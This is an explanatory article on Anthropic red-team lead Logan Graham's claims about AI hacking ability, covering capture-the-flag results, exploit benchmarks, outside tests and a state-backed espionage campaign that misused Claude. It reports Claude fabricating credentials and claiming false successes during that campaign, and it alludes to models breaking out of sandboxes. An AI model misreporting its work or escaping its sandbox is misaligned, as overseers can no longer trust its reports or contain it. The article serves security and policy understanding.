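# Logan Graham on AI hacking skills and whether they favor attackers or defenders

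## Who is Logan Graham, and what does he claim about AI and hacking?

Logan Graham is a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He leads its Frontier Red Team, which tests what dangerous people could do with the company's models. He also leads Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected defenders of computer systems early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking. Since 2025 he has argued publicly that AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into computers, and that defenders need the models before attackers get them.

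Graham studied economics at the University of British Columbia and then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar for his doctorate. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record of a hearing at which he testified on December 17, 2025, lists the doctorate's field as engineering science. Goldman (2025) instead gives the field as machine learning in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, a profile of his team for Fortune. Graham spent two years advising the UK prime minister on science and technology, and contributed to the country's AI strategy. He also worked at Google X and Babylon Health before he joined Anthropic.

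### The Frontier Red Team

A red team usually simulates attacks on its own organization to find security weaknesses before real attackers do. Graham told Goldman that his team instead exists to protect society from Anthropic's own products. Its researchers try to work out what someone who wanted to cause harm could do with a given model, and what next year's models will be able to do that this year's cannot. He described this work to Congress as building an "early warning system".

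Graham helped found the team in 2022, and by September 2025 it had about 15 researchers. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruitment post by one of them, describes the questions they study, such as whether models can design bioweapons, orchestrate large cyberattacks or defend critical infrastructure, improve themselves, run a business, and fly drones. Anthropic uses the results to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. In 2025 the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under tighter security than any earlier model.

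The team also has orders to publicize what it finds, which is unusual. Goldman reported that it was part of Anthropic's policy division, under the cofounder Jack Clark, whereas the comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical research. (Heaton, seven months earlier, placed it in both policy and research.) By November 2026, the team's mission had expanded to include defense. Anthropic's web page *Frontier Red Team* describes the job as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them, and the recent work it lists includes a service that scans open-source software for flaws.

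Graham describes himself as "AGI-pilled", meaning he expects AI models to keep getting better. He thinks people who choose to join his team are probably more inclined to this view than most. This expectation may affect how he interprets his main evidence, a set of rising test scores.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Graham's argument relies on a few ideas from computer security, which an invented example can illustrate. Thousands of websites, including a dental clinic's, use a free code library to unpack compressed files that visitors upload. Each file begins with a number that gives the size of its contents. The library reserves 1,000 bytes of memory, reads the number, and copies that many bytes there. It doesn't check whether the number is larger than 1,000. If it is, the extra bytes overwrite neighboring memory, where the program keeps information about what to do next.

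The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. Until the library's makers learn about it, it is a zero-day, so called because they have had zero days to write a fix.

To do harm through this vulnerability, someone has to write an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Here it would be a file that states a false size and contains extra bytes chosen to make the clinic's server run the attacker's commands. Writing one can be much harder than spotting the missing check, because modern systems have further protections that the extra bytes must get past.

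The makers respond with a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In this case it is a single line that rejects any file whose number is too large. A patch protects only those who install it. A large web company might do so the same evening, while the clinic, which has no technical staff, runs the old version for months. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

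Much of the damage happens in that last stretch. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the vulnerabilities of the past decade generally came from people running old software they were not maintaining. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, an outside assessment from April 2026, Chmura (2026) likewise expected more attacks in the coming months on flaws that were already public and that users had not yet patched.

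An AI model that is good at reading code can look for missing checks for the library's makers, or for a criminal who asks in the same words. Both are doing the same work until they find a flaw. Security people call such a skill dual use because it helps both attackers and defenders. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked about an espionage campaign in which attackers had misused Claude. He suggested that they had in effect asked the model to help them protect a system, and so learned where the system was weak. Graham agreed that this was one component of what happened and called it one of the key issues with cybersecurity. Magaziner thought any request to find vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. Perhaps it should, but if the model refused every flagged request, it would also stop helping the library's makers.

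Whether such a model does more good or harm depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard and costly it is to attack systems compared with defending them. The clinic shows how this balance can shift. If attackers need 90 days to turn a published patch into an exploit and the clinic installs the patch after 60, the clinic is safe. If a model lets them build the exploit in one day, the clinic is exposed for 59 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. But if the library's makers had the same model a year earlier, they would find the missing check themselves, and even the slow clinic would have the patched version before any attacker looked for the flaw.

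So the same skill can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who has it first and which step is slowest. Hansen described a "Defender's Dilemma" in which defenders start at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to be right all the time. He thought AI could reverse this if defenders adopt the tools, partly because they far outnumber attackers. But progress in finding vulnerabilities, the first step, does not automatically bring progress in the others. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new program for defenders on October 8, it wrote that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever but that the reduction in risk was still insufficient.

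### Graham's four claims

Graham's position comes down to four claims.

1. Models' hacking skills are rising fast and steadily. In his testimony of December 17, 2025, Graham said that his team had been tracking these skills since late 2022, essentially by giving models the same hacking tasks one might give a human, and had seen "a very consistent trend". In 2023 models failed at most basic tasks. In 2024 they began to complete them reliably, and in 2025 they beat humans in some head-to-head contests.

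2. The skills will spread beyond careful developers. In the same testimony he told Congress that the misuse of Claude was not a problem peculiar to Claude, that many other models could soon support such an attack, and that he expected a wider range of attackers to try. His particular worry was China. If its laboratories obtained enough advanced chips, he argued, they could train models that matched or exceeded American ones at hacking and lacked the safeguards, and American companies would no longer be in a position to notice the attacks.

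3. The outcome is a race that neither side has won in advance. Again in December 2025, Graham described the task as securing systems faster than attackers can attack them. He was "extremely optimistic" about using AI for protection. He also said he feared waking up one day to find models doing things too sophisticated for the best human experts to understand.

4. Defenders must therefore get the models first, and use them. In a television interview on July 23, 2026, which Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* reports, he explained Project Glasswing as a "head start" for defenders in patching systems that the new models could break into. He added that the fixes have to reach users quickly enough that attackers cannot strike first.

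The fourth claim depends on the other three. If the skills stayed with a few careful companies, those companies could turn attackers away, and nobody would need to hurry. If one side were bound to win, early access would change little.

Graham has said he wants defenders to have a head start, which would temporarily let the makers of the library close today's holes before attackers get a similar model. But in December 2025 he told Congress that defenders need a "permanent advantage", which is a much bigger demand. Defenders would have to find flaws, patch them and install the patches faster than attackers can exploit the flaws, with every new model and every new piece of software, at the dental clinic as well as at Google. Graham seems aware of the gap between these goals, since he said at the same hearing that making the models good enough is not sufficient and that people have to be using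 them to defend critical infrastructure.

### Whose words, and whose interest

Graham gives his own views in his December 2025 testimony, his posts on X and his interviews. Researchers such as Keane Lucas, Nicholas Carlini and Newton Cheng write the Frontier Red Team's papers, and Graham has not necessarily said what they report, even where it supports his case. For instance, in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a Chinese open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, had become strong at building exploits. That bears directly on Graham's second claim, but he is not among the paper's five authors. Similarly, Lucas argued at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2025 that defenders need to deploy the same AI tools that attackers could use, which is very nearly Graham's fourth claim, four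 months before Graham testified.

Graham's own views are sometimes hard to separate from Anthropic's. Anthropic's post *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 3, 2025) said that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", and Graham used the same phrase before Congress that December. His prepared statement partly presents the company's views. It forecasts extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a date Anthropic had already given the White House in official submissions. His spoken answers to the members' questions are probably a better guide to what he thinks himself. Some quotations in the press come from unnamed Anthropic officials, and there is no good reason to attribute those to Graham.

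Graham also works for Anthropic, which sells these models. When Goldman wrote about his team in September 2025, the company had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. She described the team as probing risks and informing the public, and also as "a kind of marketing tool" that improves Anthropic's reputation for safety. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red teaming at Columbia University, told her that the team's place in the policy division probably gave Anthropic influence in Washington. Clark expected the work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

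Anthropic's commercial interest affects some of the four claims more than others. When Graham says that models are getting very good at hacking, he is also saying that Anthropic's product is getting very good. His advice that defenders adopt the models quickly is partly advice to become customers, and he told Congress that a large fraction of the world's biggest cybersecurity companies were already using Claude. His warning about spread is mostly about competitors. The third claim, that the race is open, has the least to do with sales. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to give extra weight to tests by people Anthropic does not pay.

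Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggested to Goldman that a harder test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it put its business interests second when its own policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He thought nobody could know the answer at the time. Seven months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the center of Project Glasswing, and withheld it from commercial release because of what it could do. That is some evidence in the company's favor, though withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

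## How good has Claude become at hacking, and who has checked?

In the spring of 2025, Claude could keep up with student teams in hacking contests but solved nothing in the hardest ones. A year later, Anthropic had a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. Anthropic ran most of the tests that document this change. Outsiders have checked some of the results since April 2026. They largely confirm that Claude got much better at writing exploits, but are less sure that it improved as much at finding flaws.

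### Seven competitions in 2025

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's researchers quietly entered Claude in seven security competitions, most of them meant for people, and reported the results in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Five were capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which teams solve hacking puzzles and find a hidden string, the "flag", in each one as proof. In the other two, college teams defended a computer network against live attackers.

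| Competition | Task | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier (February) | Defend a network for 8 hours | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF (March) | Puzzles for high school students, from beginner to expert level | 32 of 41 solved, 297th of 10,460 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human (March) | Puzzles for AI and human teams | 19 of 20 solved, 30th of 161 |
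| Western Regional, final (March) | Defend a network for 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Expert puzzles | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | Expert puzzles | None solved |
| Airbnb (June) | Puzzles for invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 solved, 39th of about 180 |

Some of these ranks need adjusting. Claude placed in the top 3% at PicoCTF, but 3,927 of the teams solved nothing, and among the rest it was in the top 5%. At HackTheBox, where speed counted, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that with an on-time start, Claude would have come 22nd overall and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams.

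The amount of help Claude received also varied. In PicoCTF, it progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the puzzles into the ordinary chat window. It did far better with access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard security tools. At HackTheBox, Claude read the files and submitted its answers on its own, with several copies working on different puzzles at once.

The Airbnb contest shows most clearly where Claude's limit was. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which is one every five minutes or so, and stood in 4th place. Over the next two days it solved two more, while other teams kept going and overtook it. If the harder puzzles had merely taken Claude longer, its score should have kept rising slowly. Instead it almost stopped, so extra time was nearly worthless on problems beyond its skill. PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier consisted mostly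 of such problems. (About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF solved nothing either.)

The two defense contests are harder to judge. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they did the human teams, and in the final, Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Claude also failed in ways no person would. One server showed every visitor an aquarium animated in text characters, which filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of trying to log on. In the qualifier, it eventually stopped defending the network and wrote quasi-philosophical notes about the nature of security. These failures matter because a defender has to keep going for hours or days, whereas a quick attack on an easy target may take minutes.

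When Graham told Congress that December that models had beaten humans in some head-to-head contests, he was right, but the emphasis belongs on "some".

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Puzzles have known solutions, and somebody designed them to be solvable. From the autumn of 2025 the more informative tests used real software.

The first of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers trained it to find and patch vulnerabilities, and deliberately left out advanced exploit writing. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model must trigger a known flaw in an open-source project, given a short description of it. With one attempt and a limit of $2 per flaw, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9%. With 30 attempts, at about $45 per flaw, it succeeded on 66.7%. Repetition helped even more with flaws that nobody had reported. Sonnet 4.5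 found new flaws in 5% of projects with a single attempt and in over 33% with 30, as Anthropic reported that October. A score from a single cheap attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a patient attacker could do.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The Frontier Red Team gave it ordinary programming and analysis tools but no special instructions, and let it search open-source code in an isolated environment. The model found more than 500 high-severity zero-days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, and a member of the team or an outside researcher validated each one. "The models are extremely good at this," Graham told Axios, "and we expect them to get much better still." The validation shows that the flaws were real, but not that earlier models would have missed them or that an attacker could have used them.

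Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. But when the team asked Opus 4.6 to turn such flaws into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic noted that both exploits worked only in a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections.

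Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was much better at this second step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrote 181 working exploits on the same Firefox task and got partway on another 29. Graham is one of the post's many listed authors, so these findings are partly his. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits, and the team thinks the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

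Most of the 181 exploits seem to rely on the same two easy flaws. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a version of the test that the company ran without those two. Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts, but it achieved a complete exploit in only 4.4%. Opus 4.6 made some progress in 7.6% and never completed an exploit. So the gap between the models is real, but the count of 181 makes Mythos Preview look more versatile than it was.

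In a broader test, the team ran its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, which tests important open-source software for crashes. Each model had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the team graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. That is a low success rate, but a single success may be enough for an attacker.

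The team's best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who knew of it crash affected machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A fairer figure is the cost of the whole search, which took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

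Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. That count was partly an extrapolation, because human experts had reviewed only 198 reports. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those cases. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the team could not describe them without helping attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had them in April.

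By this time most existing benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and academics were building harder ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave results from two of these in May. For ExploitBench, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University collected 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model gets the flawed version and the patch, so it only has to write the exploit. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running any code it chose, on 21 of the 41. No other model did this even once under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude trials, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts and verified the results.

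ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran these trials too, with some standard protections switched off, which made the task easier than a real attack. However, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate only 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable.

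Cheng and colleagues also used SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. But the test had only 12 contracts, so a single contract that holds a lot of money can greatly change the total. The two academic benchmarks are therefore better evidence.

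### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its evidence is probably the most useful here, because it wrote and ran its own tests. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

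AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing and measuring attacks or defenses. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close behind.

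These networks were small and had no defenders watching, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI has also estimated how quickly these skills are growing. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, these results are good independent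 support for Graham's claim that the skills are growing fast, and they suggest that the growth is speeding up.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The analysis is independent, but Epoch AI did not run most of the tests, and many of the scores came from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. One set came from an internal test of web exploits that XBOW, a cybersecurity company with access to Mythos Preview, ran on six frontier models. Epoch AI could not confirm further details of that test with XBOW.

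### What the doubters dispute

People who call Mythos "hype" are often objecting to different things.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that the newest models' abilities follow long-term trends and do not reflect a sudden jump. It cites a successful forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark, but this is weaker evidence about hacking than AISI's or Epoch AI's. The Forum's objection applies to the later description of Mythos Preview as a "step-change" by Graham's team, but hardly to Graham's own testimony, in which he described "a very consistent trend".

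A more serious doubt is whether the recent rise in discovered flaws comes from better models or from more searching. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

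The maintainers of curl, a code library that transfers data over the internet, had a similar experience. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in code that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced issues than the earlier tools had. His account is evidence against a leap in finding flaws, but not against a leap in exploiting them. It is also a single case, and an unusually hard one, since curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world.

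Half a year later, the maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analyzing programs, got a very different result. After fixing the bugs that a rival OpenAI service had found, the maintainer signed up for Anthropic's free scanner, which sent 372 reports. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes testing every report and finding no false positives. Radare2 has over a million lines of code and is mostly one person's hobby, so it probably had more bugs left to find than curl did. Anthropic had also had six more months to develop the scanner.

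Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check the count. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the 244-page safety report on Mythos Preview gives no number of zero-days, and the "thousands" appear only in the launch posts. This objection was fair in April, when almost none of the flaws had patches, but it has weakened since. By the summer Anthropic was reporting more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities that it and about 50 partners had found, and Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

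Anthropic cited those figures in reply to a different critic. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reports that an unnamed industry figure with access to Project Glasswing said some of the public statements "were exaggerated". He thought it was wrong to suggest that a single command could send the model off to hack critical systems. He may well be right on this point. Anthropic's figures do not address his objection, because they are about finding flaws in software and he was talking about breaking into working systems. AISI's results are more relevant, but its ranges had no defenders.

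Claude is also worse at fixing flaws than at finding them, which matters for Graham's hope that defenders will benefit. In October 2025, only 15% of Sonnet 4.5's patches matched the human-written ones, as graded by Claude, though some of the others may have been correct. The radare2 maintainer found that Anthropic's proposed patches often needed rework because they treated the symptom or left similar bugs in nearby code. Endor Labs, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5, a mid-2026 general-release model that differs from Mythos 5 only in having stricter safeguards. The model scored 59.8% for keeping the software working and 19.0% for making it secure.

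### Will Mythos "look quite dumb"?

In May 2026 Graham predicted that within a year Mythos would "look quite dumb" beside newer models. In the seven months since, Anthropic has released three successors.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78% on ExploitBench, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as "only modestly above" its predecessor on such tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

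The newest results are stronger. Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. But Carlini and colleagues warned in April that a model may do well on known flaws because it remembers them.

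Mozilla's experience is better evidence. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox vulnerabilities, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The two scanning campaigns may have differed in other ways, and Mozilla works closely with Anthropic. But a doubling between two models about ten weeks apart is the kind of progress Graham had in mind.

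Prices have fallen as well. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview for the same amount of text. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices for Mythos 5.2 that are a fifth lower again. A defender or attacker with a fixed budget can now make at least two and a half times as many attempts as with Mythos Preview, and the CyberGym results suggest how much those extra attempts can matter.

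The evidence so far does not fully support Graham's forecast, which runs until May 2027. Mythos Preview looks expensive and somewhat outdated, but it wrote full exploits for half the flaws in ExploitBench, so it does not look dumb beside a model that does moderately better. The November figures compare Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so they do not establish how much Mythos 5.2 has improved on Mythos Preview.

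## Does Graham think AI will favor attackers or defenders?

Graham thinks AI could favor either attackers or defenders, depending on which side uses the models first. In 2025 he talked about a race, and by 2026 he was talking more specifically about how many months defenders had left.

### A conditional answer

In September 2025, Graham wrote on X that how to make AI hacking skills favor defenders was "a really hard question". He sounded more hopeful before the House Committee on Homeland Security that December. He was encouraged by start-ups that use models creatively to outpace attackers, and thought these "white hat" companies, which hack systems to protect them, might matter most in winning the race.

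But his optimism depended on attackers lacking equally good models of their own. He argued that Chinese state-backed attackers had used Claude because the best models were American, and that this was why Anthropic could detect and stop them.

Graham also told Congress that AI had already let attackers operate at a new scale, and that more sophisticated attacks might follow "very possibly very soon". Less than four months later, in April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported a sophisticated exploit in which Claude Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine without human help. Graham told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months.

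In December, Graham asked for a "permanent advantage" for defenders, but in July he spoke only of a "head start." He may have lowered his hopes, or he may have been describing Project Glasswing, which could never give defenders more than a head start.

His team has predicted that AI will make things harder for defenders in the short term but leave them better off in the long run. In an August 2025 post on hacking competitions, Anthropic expected defenders to have a harder time "at least in the near term", because models were speeding up simple attacks and an attacker needs to succeed only once. In its April 2026 post on Mythos Preview, the team predicted that the long-run benefit to defenders would come after a rough transition.

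That post compared the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers help attackers find bugs too, but they are now a routine part of defense. The comparison is reasonable for the long run but less reassuring about the transition, because a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a skilled person must then work out whether and how it can be exploited. Mythos Preview can often do that too.

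### The espionage campaign of 2025

Graham's main example of a real attack is the campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including foreign governments and global companies. A human operator chose the targets. Claude then scouted several at once, searched them for weaknesses, tried to break in, and sorted what it extracted by intelligence value. Many of its tools were open-source programs that defenders also use.

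Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that one operator with Claude could match a ten-person team. But only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude invented credentials and reported successes that hadn't happened, so the operators had to check its results. They also had to approve the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding what data to take. The campaign used no new techniques.

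These figures warrant caution because they come from Anthropic's own investigation, and Graham called the ten-person comparison preliminary. The 80 to 90% is a share of tasks, and the remaining tasks included the most important decisions. The campaign is evidence that Claude made the attackers faster, but not that it made them more successful, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into.

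Anthropic attributed the campaign to China partly because the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and took national holidays off. That schedule also suggests the campaign still depended on people, although Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief who testified beside Graham, warned that AI would free attackers from the need for food and sleep.

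Coates agreed that the methods might not be new, but thought that using AI to coordinate a whole attack was a critical development. The defenders' response was also slow by comparison. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent another ten days banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities.

Anthropic has since published two broader reports on misuse. The Frontier Red Team's June 2026 report, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These bans show that the espionage campaign was not an isolated case. But the number of bans doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded or how many groups were involved, since one group can hold many accounts.

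Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) highlights the report's most relevant finding for Graham's argument, which is that individuals can now use AI to run campaigns at that level. In 2025, Graham had described a well-resourced, state-sponsored group.

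The attackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This may mean that restricting the strongest models worked, or that people misused them without being noticed. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker.

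### What helps attackers

The most familiar argument that AI favors attackers is that they need only one success. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organization. If they try 30, the chance of at least one success is 96%. If AI makes each attempt take little effort, an attacker who doesn't care which organization they breach can keep adding targets. But each organization's risk is still 10%, and a spy who wants one particular ministry's files gains much less. After breaking in, an attacker must also complete later steps, which an alert defender may notice.

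Easier access to expertise is probably the bigger change. Coates told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI was mainly reducing the time, cost and skill that existing threats require, rather than creating new kinds of threat. States used to carry out most advanced attacks, and they aimed them at selected targets. He expected hospitals, schools and small businesses to face them too. At the same hearing, Royal Hansen of Google reported another early sign, malware that uses a language model to write new malicious functions while it is running, though he called this development "still nascent".

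AI makes expertise cheaper for defenders as well. Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. Companies hire such testers to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a cheap AI tester helps any company that uses it. A school with no security staff may not know that it could use one.

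The third advantage is that patches arrive late. Coates cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers needed a median of five days to begin mass exploitation of flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. These medians cover different sets of flaws, so the real gap may not be exactly 27 days, but it is clearly large.

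According to the same Verizon report, only 20% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, which limits how much any of this matters. The rest began some other way, such as with a stolen password, and even a perfect bug-finding model would leave most of those routes open.

### What helps defenders

A company that sells closed software has the source code, while attackers usually have only the finished program, which is harder to analyze. This advantage does not extend to open-source software, which anyone can read and which many commercial products contain.

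Defenders can also scan code before they release it. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had built a tool that reviews a program with a single command and suggests patches. Such tools help most with new code and do little for the old, neglected systems that Hansen blamed for most of the past decade's vulnerabilities, unless somebody scans those too. Models also write a growing share of new code. Anthropic said in August 2025 that this could help or hurt security, because models might learn to write secure code or might repeat the same mistakes in many programs.

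Hansen argued that defenders outnumber attackers, but warned that many defenders do not yet use AI. He compared them to the cobbler's children, who have no shoes. Google had shown that AI can help defenders when its Big Sleep system found a flaw that attackers already knew about and planned to use. Google reported the flaw for patching before they could. Still, an attacker can run many copies of a model at once, so having more defenders will not help if most of them do not use AI.

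The best argument that AI will favor defenders is that they can remove a flaw for good, whereas attackers have to keep finding new ones. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each patch leaves fewer for the next attacker. But Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox with earlier models' help, and Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Either many flaws remained, or better models find flaws that weaker ones miss. In the second case, every new model starts another race to find flaws, even in software that looked clean, and a permanent advantage would require defenders to find them first every time.

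Removing whole classes of flaws would last longer. Anthropic mentions the idea of using models to translate old C and C++ code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors automatically. In the file-unpacking library from the earlier example, ordinary Rust code would stop the program before the extra bytes overwrote anything. That would be the kind of permanent gain Graham wants, though only for that type of error.

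Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This complicates Graham's case for giving defenders the best models first, because these defenders had to use a Chinese model instead.

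### How long did the head start last?

Graham's forecast of six to 18 months, made on April 7, 2026, put the earliest rival release in October. The rivals were quicker.

There were signs of this from the start. The Axios article with his forecast also reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small group of companies. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke that month of "similar results to Anthropic". By June 23, eleven weeks after the forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

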